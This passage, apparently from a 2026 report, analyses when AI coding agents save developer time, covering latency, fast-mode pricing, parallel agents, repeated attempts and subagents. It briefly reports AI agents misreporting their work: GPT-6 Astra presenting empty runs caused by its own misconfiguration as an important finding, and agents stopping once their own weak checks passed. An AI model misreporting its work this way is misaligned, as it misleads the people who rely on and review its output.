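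By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success to focus on.

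METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that calls for judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Even so, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

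### Results on real work

Companies have begun to publish success rates for work their staff hand to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents working without help succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Better models may explain only part of the increase, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate.

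These rates are much lower than benchmark horizons suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used benchmark scores to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That was 133 times the estimate for real work inside OpenAI (an implied horizon of about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared matched models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 and 41 times as long.

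The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described. If these made up a fifth of the total, even a perfect model would succeed at most 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon would be close to zero. Such tasks belong in a developer's own log, though, because the developer does lose time on them.

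The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the output as it would judge an employee's. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could automate the task. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

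A score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the output is usable. Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every October task if a person had submitted it, and the requirements that the models met may have been the easier ones. An employee might still save time by starting from such a draft if it can be fixed quickly. METR's pilot comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 suggests that better models can save time even before their work meets Epoch's standard.

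Epoch's test also leaves out the task where AI succeeded most clearly, which was making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped the task and now partly automates it. The remaining tasks are the ones that models cannot yet do well enough, so the scores are a poor guide to how much of Epoch's work AI could take over.

### When developers stop reading the code

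As long as a developer reads every line, better output saves time only gradually. If they can safely stop reading, most of the review time disappears, and the time saved can increase sharply.

In a made-up example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, prompting and waiting take 5 minutes and reading the result takes 20. A fraction f of the results contain a fault that the tests miss. Reading always catches the fault, which then takes 10 minutes to fix. If nobody reads the code, the fault takes 600 minutes to deal with later. The expected time is 25 + 10f minutes with reading and 5 + 600f minutes without.

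| Results with a fault the tests miss | Minutes per task, read | Minutes per task, unread |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 65 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 35 |
| 3.4% | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| 1% | 25.1 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 25.0 | 5.6 |

For a developer who reads all the generated code, cutting the fault rate from 10% to 1% saves less than a minute per task. If the developer then stops reading the code, that saves another 14 minutes. Below a fault rate of 3.4%, each further percentage point reduction saves 6 minutes per task if nobody reads the code, but only 6 seconds if somebody does. At a fault rate of 10%, however, leaving the code unread takes longer than doing the task by hand.

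The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a fault can do. If each fault took up 6,000 minutes, reading the output would be worthwhile until the fault rate fell to about 0.3%. A fault can also spread to work that depends on it. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results in October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that relied on it.

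Faults that testing misses can be hard to notice because the output looks finished. Hong and colleagues found that in one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusions could easily have accepted that finding.

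Low fault rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3.4%, a team would need about 90 results in a row without a fault. For a rate below 1%, it would need about 300. These results must resemble the work the team plans to use without reading, and a new model or type of task makes the old results less relevant.

Short trials can therefore exaggerate the benefit. A team that merges 20 unread changes a month, with a fault rate of 1%, will introduce no faults in about four months out of five. In those months each task seems to take 5 minutes, but the long-run average is 11. The team can keep its estimate up to date by reading a random sample of the changes it would otherwise leave unread. Reading one in ten would add about 2 minutes per task and give some warning if the fault rate began to rise.

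## Latency: what waiting costs and how to reduce it

A faster tool lowers c, the developer time each attempt takes, if it shortens a wait the developer would have sat through. How much time it saves also depends on which part of the wait gets shorter.

### Where the time goes

When a developer sends an agent a prompt, the request may first have to queue for a server. The model then reads the prompt and any code that comes with it. The delay before its output begins is called the time to first token. The model then generates the rest of its output token by token. When it calls a tool, such as a file search, it stops until the tool returns a result. Builds and tests are often much slower than other tool calls, and a faster model doesn't shorten them.

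Suppose an agent generates 30,000 tokens and runs tests for four minutes in one turn (everything it does between receiving a prompt and stopping).

| Tokens per second | Generation (minutes) | Tests (minutes) | Whole turn (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.3 | 4 | 12.3 |
| 150 | 3.3 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 750 | 0.7 | 4 | 4.7 |

Going from 60 to 300 tokens a second makes generation five times faster, but the whole turn only about 2.2 times faster. If generation takes up a share g of the turn and becomes k times faster, the turn becomes 1/(1 − g + g/k) times faster. Here g is 68%, so even instant generation would make the turn only about 3.1 times faster. As models get faster, test time matters more. Halving it saves two minutes at any generation speed, which is 16% of the turn at 60 tokens a second and 35% at 300.

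The example leaves out queueing and the time to first token, which add a delay to each request, and an agent sends a new request after every tool call. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a latency of 1.1 seconds for the fast version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that latency, 60 requests would add 66 seconds to the turn, and the overall speedup from generating tokens five times faster would fall from 2.2 times to 2.0 times.

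Some debugging is mostly waiting for the machine. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tracked down a bug in an Intel driver with help from AI. The fix was one line, but finding it took 24 debugging patches and 18 kernel restarts.

An agent's design also affects the wait. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared querying a model once with having one, two or several agents work on the same task. The tests covered five kinds of task, including code generation and the detection of security flaws, and used six open-weight models on three hardware platforms. Set-ups with several agents took 6.07 times as long as a single query on average, and 160 times as long in the worst combination of task and hardware. The single query was also the most accurate on average in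 four of the five kinds of task.

These tasks were narrower than a change to a large repository, where an agent may need to search files and run tests, so the ratios may not hold there. But the ratios suggest that a more elaborate scaffold can add more waiting time than a faster model removes.

### From seconds to minutes

In the 2025 trial, developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting, and they disagreed about whether it mattered. Waits may have been longer than that average on some tasks, because Becker and colleagues saw no AI use in about 16% of the recordings where it was allowed.

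The figure also predates long agent runs. At 60 tokens a second, a model takes 50 seconds to generate 3,000 tokens, about as many as it might have generated in the trial, and more than eight minutes to generate 30,000. The longer agent runs that developers described in interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) included one developer's runs of 15 to 20 minutes and another's of 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes.

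Few people would watch an agent for 20 minutes. If a developer does other useful work for 18 of those minutes, only two minutes of attended waiting count towards c. A long run can therefore take up less of the developer's time than a five-minute run they watch from start to finish.

Developers also lose time when they switch to other work while an agent runs. Let w be the length of the wait, and let s be the time lost to switching tasks, checking on the agent and getting back into the first task. A developer who has other useful work can lose only the smaller of the two by waiting when w is less than s and switching otherwise.

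If s is 5 minutes, the developer in the example above should switch to other work during both the 12.3-minute and 5.7-minute waits, and loses 5 minutes either way. Generating tokens five times faster finishes the task sooner but saves no developer time. If the team also cuts the tests from four minutes to two, the wait falls to 3.7 minutes and staying is better. If s is 15 minutes, perhaps because the other work needs deep concentration, the developer should stay through either wait, and faster generation saves the full 6.7 minutes.

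### The cost of interruption

Estimating s is the hard part. Much research on interruptions treats resumption lag, the time a person needs to pick up a task again, as the main drawback of leaving it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents add a second drawback. An agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, so a person who turns to something else has to keep track of both the agent and the other task.

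The researchers interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Eleven said they switched to another work task while waiting, and seven mentioned using their phone or social media. Participants found it hard to choose what to do because they couldn't predict the wait. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The researchers tried having a language model predict the length of each wait, but dropped the idea because the predictions were inaccurate and usually too long.

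Staying to watch an agent can help if the developer catches mistakes early. Ten of the 12 developers often watched their agents, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running log hard to follow, and one often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

Pu and colleagues then observed 16 people during 119 waits, with a median length of about 75 seconds. Half the participants built small web applications and half generated videos. With the ordinary interface, participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs. With a side chat that could read the agent's work and answer questions about it, they left in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs.

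Participants rated their progress during waits at a median of 5 out of 7 with the side chat and 2 without it. They also found the work more mentally demanding with the side chat (5 compared with 2.5). The experiment did not vary the agent's speed or test whether people finished their tasks sooner, so it can't be used to estimate s. It does show that people often leave when a wait lasts little more than a minute.

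Developers can roughly estimate how long they take to resume a task by noting when they return to it and when they next make a useful change. That time will depend on what they did while the agent was working. They probably have to recall much more about the task after reviewing a colleague's pull request than after answering a short message.

### Running several agents at once

Developers can also fill the wait by starting another agent. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly ran several AI coding sessions at once. Participants consistently cited idle time as a reason for starting another session, and most commonly ran three at a time. They estimated that parallel sessions made up 45% of their coding, but they were recruited because they worked this way, so other developers probably do it less.

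Suppose each turn needs *a* minutes of the developer's time for prompting and review. A developer who works with one agent and waits for it completes a turn every *w* + *a* minutes. One who runs enough agents to stay busy completes a turn every *a* + *s* minutes, which, as before, is faster only if *s* is less than *w*. Staying busy takes about 1 + *w*/(*a* + *s*) agents.

With a 12.3-minute wait, four minutes of prompting and review, and two minutes lost to switching, three agents are enough to keep the developer busy. The developer completes a turn every 6 minutes, compared with 16.3 minutes for one agent at ordinary speed and 9.7 minutes for one that generates tokens five times faster. Making all three agents faster would not help, because the developer's attention is the limit. But if switching takes eight minutes instead of two, each turn takes 12 minutes of the developer's time, and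 the single fast agent is the better choice.

All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring sessions took effort. One had forgotten what they told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Others had not noticed that an agent had stopped to ask a question. To avoid overlapping changes, 11 of the 14 divided work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One participant reported that reconciling overlapping work in the same repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Overlapping tasks also make it harder to record how long each one took.

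Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel and shows which agents need attention. They tested it on 16 developers, who had up to 20 minutes to complete six small tasks. With the tool, the developers finished an average of 5.69 tasks, compared with 4.19 without it, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. At the busiest point, they ran an average of 3.3 agents at once, up from 2.3.

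The 63% gain suggests that better supervision can reduce s. It is not an estimate of what parallel work saves, since participants could run several agents with or without the tool. The tasks left out code review and merging, which would have taken more of the developer's attention. Participants did not feel significantly more in control of the agents with the tool.

When developers run coding agents in parallel, the time needed to review the output may limit them well before the number of agents does. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents generating 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five tokens a second. A developer who tried to read everything would fall behind even one agent.

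### Paying for faster serving

AI companies now sell faster generation. Anthropic offers a fast mode that makes some Claude models up to 2.5 times faster at a higher price per token. It runs the same model with different serving settings, and Anthropic says quality stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the gain is mainly in generation speed rather than time to first token.

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a similar service for software that calls its models directly. OpenAI promises steadier speed when demand is high, which matters to a developer deciding whether to stay and wait. It guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. iGeeksBlog's *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context to ChatGPT* reports up to twice the speed for twice the price on the newer GPT-6 Astra.

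| Model in fast mode | Speed compared with standard | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to 2.5 times | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Up to 2.5 times | $16 / $80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 2.5 times | $10 / $60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Up to 2 times | $20 / $100 |

The premium for fast mode has fallen quickly. Anthropic charged up to six times the standard rate when it introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported. For Opus 5.5, the fast price is twice the standard one, according to the guide claudefa.st.

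At that price, the extra speed is usually worth paying for if the developer would otherwise sit and wait. In the 30,000-token example, going from 60 to 150 tokens a second saves five minutes. On Opus 5.5, it adds 60 cents for output, plus at most $4 per million input tokens. Five minutes of developer time costs $12.50 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its participants. If the developer is doing other work anyway, the task finishes earlier but no developer time is saved.

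Switching to fast mode partway through a conversation costs more, because the developer pays the full fast price for everything the model has to read again. Rereading 200,000 tokens of earlier conversation would cost $1.60 on Opus 5.5.

Specialised hardware offers larger gains. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster, at up to 750 tokens a second, for a limited group of customers. Cerebras, which makes the chips, says in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) that quality does not suffer. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), a Chinese news report, an Ultrafast version of GPT-6.1 Sol generates up to 300 tokens a second in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is up to eight times the standard speed.

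A smaller model can be faster still, but it may be less reliable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) describes a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second, and OpenAI's *Speed* calls it "less-capable". A developer who switches to such a model should check whether p has fallen, since one extra failed attempt can take more time than the faster model saves.

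Advertised speeds also need checking on real runs. WorkOS ran the same coding job four times on each of several OpenAI services. The faster paid tier for direct access cut the median run by about eight minutes, from 1,544 to 1,052 seconds. Codex's own fast mode, which OpenAI's *Speed* lists as 1.5 times faster, made Codex about 1.4 times faster, but that only matched the standard tier for direct access. In one run, 11 server errors pushed the total to 4,293 seconds, adding far more time than any of the fast modes saved.

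OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast by default when a system fails. OpenAI says Ultrafast cut investigations from hours to minutes and let engineers pursue several possible causes without splitting their attention. The company is describing its own product, without a comparison group. Its account does point to a case where waiting matters even if the engineer does something else in the meantime, because the outage continues.

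No field trial appears to have isolated the effect of latency by giving developers different response speeds and timing their work. Fast modes would make such a trial fairly easy to run, since they change the speed without changing the model. Until someone runs one, the time developers save from lower latency has to be calculated rather than measured.

### Choosing by the length of the wait

| Choice | Seconds | Minutes | An hour |
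|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and wait | Usually best | Best if switching takes longer than the wait | Rarely sensible |
| Switch task | Usually takes longer than the wait | Works for small jobs that are easy to put down | Usually best |
| Run several agents | Little to gain | Works if the tasks are independent and quick to review | Works, but finished results can pile up |
| Pay for faster serving | Saves a little on each wait | Saves most if the developer would have stayed | Saves little developer time, but helps if the work is urgent |

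Pu and colleagues cite long-standing guidelines that people lose their flow after waiting about one second, and their attention wanders after about ten. Short waits can also add up. A developer who waits 20 seconds 40 times a day loses more than 13 minutes, and faster serving reduces that total.

Waits of a few minutes are the hardest to use well. A developer can stay on task by planning the next prompt or reading the code that the agent is about to change. They can also rest for some of the time. Pu and colleagues cite research suggesting that short breaks help people sustain their attention. Developers can shorten the wait by having the agent run only the relevant tests while it works, and the full suite once at the end.

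For an hour-long run, an alert when the agent needs input is more useful than a faster model. If the agent stops after five minutes with a question and the developer comes back at the end of the hour, 55 minutes have passed with no progress. The developer may have used that time well, but the task will finish almost an hour late.

Speed that costs extra today may soon be standard. 许, in *OpenAI高管预判*, reports that OpenAI's ordinary serving became about 60% faster in three months. Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, expects Ultrafast speeds to be close to the default within one to two years. At 14 times the speed, an hour of pure generation would take a little over four minutes, so developers would be tempted to sit and wait for some runs that they now leave unattended.

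## Inference compute: when more attempts or longer reasoning help

In the 2025 trial, models in Cursor rarely generated more than a few thousand tokens at a time. Becker and colleagues suggested running many attempts in parallel and letting a model choose among them, but did not test how much time this would save.

Developers can use more inference compute on a task in three main ways. A model can reason for longer before it answers or acts. Several agents can attempt the same task independently, and a judge (a test suite, a model or a person) selects one result. Or a main agent can divide the task among other agents.

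A larger bill does not always mean more reasoning. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at the software company JetBrains, found that the median call to a model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Agents resend the earlier conversation at every turn, so most of the tokens are old text that the model processes again.

### Longer reasoning

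Many models now have a setting for how much they reason. Claude Opus 5's options are low, medium, high, xhigh and max, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its settings. The highest used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest, and the score on the company's general index rose from 58 to 66. The model scored 65 at xhigh for $2.72 per task, and max added one point but cost 38% more, at $3.76 per task.

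More effort can also make results worse, as The Decoder notes. Agarwal and colleagues summarise benchmark studies in which accuracy peaked at an intermediate cost and failed attempts cost more than successful ones. The extra tokens came from agents rereading files, retrying in loops and continuing after they had a passing solution. Some of this is probably because hard tasks use more tokens and fail more often, but it still means that a long run is not a sign of a good result.

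The best effort setting depends on the model. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found the newer Fable 5.2 worthwhile only at high effort, and less efficient at medium and low. A developer who wants a quick, cheap answer may do better with a smaller model than with a large one at low effort.

Thinking time also isn't a good guide when comparing different models. The web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) tested several models on Rails coding tasks at their default settings. Muse took 16 minutes per run and spent 82% of that time thinking. Sol took five minutes, cost a third as much and scored eight points higher.

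### Several attempts at the same task

If each attempt has a probability p of being usable, and attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is usable is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of being usable, five attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one usable result. The developer benefits only if the judge picks a usable one. If the judge does so 70% of the time when one exists, the developer receives a usable result about 65% of the time.

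The judge's 70% is less impressive than it looks, because picking at random would succeed 43% of the time when a usable attempt exists (40% divided by 92%). A judge that did no better would give the developer a usable result 40% of the time, the same as a single attempt, at five times the cost.

Real attempts are not independent either, because they usually share a model, a prompt and a repository, and so lack the same information. If nothing in the repository explains why an odd-looking line of code has to stay, all five attempts may delete it.

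When p differs between tasks, the chance of at least one usable attempt is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the tasks. That average is never higher than the value calculated from the average p, and it can be much lower. Suppose a model always succeeds on 20% of tasks, never succeeds on 40%, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 40%. Its average usable rate is still 40%. The table compares this model with one that has a 40% chance on every task. The judge again picks a usable attempt 70% of the time when one exists, except on tasks where every attempt is usable, where it always picks one.

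| Attempts | Same odds: at least one usable | Same odds: after judging | Odds vary: at least one usable | Odds vary: after judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 78% | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 92% | 65% | 59% | 47% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% | 60% | 48% |

When the odds of success vary from task to task, five attempts raise the usable rate by only seven percentage points, and another five add about one more. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and never solved another third. If it had even odds on each attempt at the rest, five attempts would include a success on 66% of all these tasks, compared with 97% if attempts were independent and had even odds on every task.

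Using different models, or giving each attempt different instructions, may make the errors less similar. When every attempt fails because the same fact is missing, finding that fact and adding it to the prompt is more efficient than running more attempts.

### Choosing among the attempts

Running a test suite is the cheapest way to judge an attempt. It works best when the tests already cover the behaviour that the developer wants, but they often don't, because the task is to add something new. METR's review of AI changes also showed that passing tests isn't enough for a maintainer to accept a change.

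Tests that an agent writes for itself are weaker still. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) examines 17 runs in which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt a program from scratch. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its checks passed. One agent rebuilding a database tool had never connected to a database in its tests. Many of the benchmark's hidden tests still failed.

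Lyu and colleagues also summarise earlier research showing that extra inference compute raises scores when a verifier can choose among the attempts, but not consistently without one. Extra compute is therefore better suited to tasks with a firm check, such as fixing a reproducible bug or rewriting a program that must produce the same output as the old one, than to matters of style and project convention, which have no such check.

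Becker and colleagues also mention self-consistency, which takes the answer that most attempts agree on. Two correct changes can look quite different, so code attempts have to be compared by what the programs do. Voting can also do harm when attempts share errors. If p is 40% and all the wrong attempts contain the same mistake, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, worse than a single attempt.

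Lyu and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the gain from choosing the better of two runs. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 percentage points, on average, in the share of hidden tests passed, so the better run is about 3.5 points above the average run. A judge that always picked the better run would gain those 3.5 points for twice the price. A judge that picked it 70% of the time would gain about 1.4 points, assuming it was no more accurate when the difference was large.

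If no automatic judge is good enough, the developer has to read the attempts. In the earlier example of a short attempt, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, an attempt takes 15 minutes of the developer's time and repairs take 10. The table gives the expected minutes per task, assuming that review takes 10 of the 15 minutes, the attempts run in parallel and the developer always recognises a usable result.

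| Approach | Same odds on every task | Odds vary between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 55 | 55 |
| Five attempts, automatic judge picks one | 43 | 51 |
| Five attempts, developer stops at the first usable one | 42 | 65 |
| Five attempts, developer reads all of them | 69 | 86 |

Reading all five attempts takes longer than doing the task by hand. Stopping at the first usable attempt works as well as the automatic judge if every task has the same odds of success. When the odds vary, it slows the developer down, because they read five failures on every task the model can never do. A developer without a good judge should give up after one or two rejected attempts, unless the failures look accidental.

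### Dividing the work among agents

Some coding tools let a main agent start subagents, which work on parts of the task in parallel and report back. Lyu and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks in which an agent builds a whole program or library. NL2Repo supplies only a written specification, while ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the original program, which the agent can run to compare outputs. They drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and scored each result by the share of hidden tests it passed. They repeated the ProgramBench comparison with newer models, using only ten tasks and one run per task for Claude Opus 5.5.

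| Model and benchmark | One agent's score | Gain from subagents (points) | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 2.9 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 1.2 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 1.5 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 4.7 | 2.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, ProgramBench | 90.7% | 4.7 | 3.1 times |

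These gains are small compared with the 7-point difference between repeated runs, and a single task can account for much of an average change. One task contributed 2.5 points of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain. Opus 5.5 gained 12.6 to 18.6 points on three hard tasks and almost nothing on the others. On ten NL2Repo tasks, Opus 5.5 scored lower with subagents than without, mainly because of one task.

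Subagents did not reliably save time either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they cut the average NL2Repo run from 27 minutes to 19, but ProgramBench runs still took about 40 minutes. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. Two single-agent runs on ProgramBench would have cost about $11, while one run with subagents cost $18. Choosing between the two single-agent runs, even with the judge that is right 70% of the time, would have produced a slightly larger gain for less money.

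The case for subagents is stronger on hard tasks. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of 8.8 points with subagents, at almost four times the cost. A single agent gained 6.7 points, at 50% more cost, from a one-sentence instruction to try out the whole original program before writing anything and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. Most of the subagents' benefit therefore seems to have come from extra checking. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for longer before stopping, subagents added 2.8 points and the instruction added nothing.

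Subagents also start with an empty conversation, and a developer can do the same for a single agent by restarting it on the existing code. In one long run with GPT-6.1 Sol, an agent that kept its old conversation spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed the same tests. Agents that started a new conversation with the same code passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

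More agents can mean more code to review. In the researchers' long runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the median program had about 11,400 lines with subagents and 4,200 with a single agent at the same cost. The larger programs had shorter, simpler functions, which should be easier to read individually, but a developer reviewing every line would have nearly three times as many to read.

Combining the parts can also introduce faults. While building a compiler, one main agent added a check that rejected a string followed by a line break, which every import line in the language contains. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and did not notice the problem. Two of 30 long runs with subagents ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of 38 runs with a single agent.

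These results concern new programs built over many minutes or hours, while the tasks in the 2025 trial were changes to existing code. Lyu and colleagues point out that fixing an issue usually means changing a few lines in one place, which leaves little work to divide among subagents. Subagents would probably have helped the developers in the trial less than a better single attempt.

### Waiting longer for a better result

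Claude Fable 5.2 currently illustrates the trade-off between latency and reliability. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model, at its highest effort setting, first of 74 on the company's index, with a score of 65. It is also among the slowest and most expensive.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort | Median of comparable models |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 65 | 40 |
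| Minutes per task | 44.1 | 12.9 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 275 million | 72.8 million |

Each task cost $26.54 on average, and the model took 232 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. The index combines nine evaluations, only some of which involve coding, so tasks in a particular repository could take much more or less time. The score comes from a later version of the index than Fable 5.1's score of 66, so it does not show that the newer model is worse.

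Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, which measures the whole run, including tool calls and shell commands. Each score is the average of three attempts, not the best of three, so it is closer to how often a single attempt is usable.

A developer who loses five minutes by switching to other work and back loses the same amount whether the model runs for 13 minutes or 44. The slower model delivers its result half an hour later but takes no more of the developer's time, so it is an improvement if even slightly more of its results are usable.

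If the alternative is instead a model that finishes in one minute, the developer would wait for it, so the slow model adds four minutes. When a usable result saves 50 minutes before counting the time spent on the attempt, the slow model has to raise the usable rate by eight percentage points to make up for this. If the work needs ten exchanges with the model, the extra waiting could reach 40 minutes. High effort is therefore a good fit for work that the developer can hand over in one prompt, but a poor fit for a conversation.

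Fast mode can reduce the delay, but it doubles the price of Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), which would add $26.54 to the cost of the average task. If generation took up the whole 44 minutes, fast mode at its top speed would cut the run to about 18 minutes. At $150 an hour, the extra cost equals 10.6 minutes of developer time, so fast mode is worth it only if it saves at least that much time the developer would otherwise spend waiting instead of doing other work.

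Repeated attempts add less delay than longer reasoning because they can run at the same time, but the judge has to wait for the slowest one. If each attempt takes between 10 and 20 minutes, with every length equally likely, a single attempt averages 15 minutes and the slowest of five averages about 18.

### What token spending shows

Some companies have measured engineers' productivity by the number of tokens they consume. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the two are closely related by matching the token records of 404 JetBrains engineers with their commits over five weeks in the summer of 2026. This let them compare each engineer's weeks of heavy token use with the same engineer's weeks of light use.

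In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th percentile. Most of this variation was between engineers. Commits and related measures explained 38% of the differences in spending between engineers, but only 13% of the week-to-week changes in an individual engineer's spending.

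The weak relationship does not mean that most tokens were wasted. Weeks without commits accounted for 4% of tokens, although up to about two fifths of spending did not vary with the week's commits. That share includes the fixed cost of using an agent, as well as research, planning and abandoned attempts. In a separate company survey, technical staff had used their coding agent for something besides writing code in 89% of their evaluations. When asked what had made them lose time, they most often mentioned wrong or poor-quality output.

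The study can't show what would happen if a company made engineers spend more, because the engineers chose how much to use the agents. Commits are also a rough measure of work, and the records do not show how long any task took. The survey respondents reported saving a median of ten hours a week, but the 2025 trial showed that such estimates can be far from measured time.

Tokens per commit is an unreliable measure of efficiency. A week with twice as many commits had only about 20% more tokens, so engineers used about 40% fewer tokens per commit and looked more efficient just because they were busy. A new model was also released during the study, and weeks in which engineers used it had about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. A team tracking tokens per commit would have concluded that its efficiency had fallen, even if the new model had saved everyone time.

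### Comparing the extra cost with the time saved

Token spending becomes informative when a developer compares it with time on the same kind of task. Let T₁ and T₂ be the expected developer time per task before and after the change, K₁ and K₂ the token costs, and V the value of a minute of the developer's time. The extra compute pays if

V · (T₁ − T₂) > K₂ − K₁

If repair time stays the same, the time saved is Δp·(H − r) − Δc. Here Δp is the rise in the share of results that are usable, H − r is the time a usable result saves before subtracting the time spent on the attempt, and Δc is any extra time spent waiting, prompting or reviewing.

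At $150 an hour, V is $2.50 a minute. The table shows how much the usable rate must rise to justify an extra token cost if the developer spends no additional time on each attempt.

| Extra token cost per task | H − r = 20 minutes | H − r = 50 minutes | H − r = 400 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 points | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| $10 | 20 points | 8 points | 1 point |
| $26.54 | 53 points | 21 points | 2.7 points |

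A very expensive run is much easier to justify on a day-long job than on a half-hour one. Delay can matter more than the price of the run. Five more minutes of attended waiting or review would add ten points to each figure in the middle column.

A model can cost many times more than another and still cost little per run. On the Rails tasks, Luna cost about 1.4 cents per run. Claude Opus scored 19 points higher and cost 132 times as much, but its cost of about $1.90 per run equals that of only 45 seconds of developer time. If those 19 points carried over to the usable rate, Claude Opus would save 9.5 minutes on a task where H − r is 50 minutes.

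How much time repeated attempts save depends on whether the odds of success vary between tasks. In the example with five attempts and an automatic judge, the developer saves about 12 minutes, worth $31, if every task has the same odds, but under four minutes, worth about $9, if the odds vary. The four extra attempts cost $7.60 at $1.90 each, so when the odds vary, only about $1.40 is left to pay for the judge. Before paying for five attempts on every task, a developer can rerun some failed tasks from the log to see how often a second attempt succeeds.

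## Prompts, context files and scaffolds

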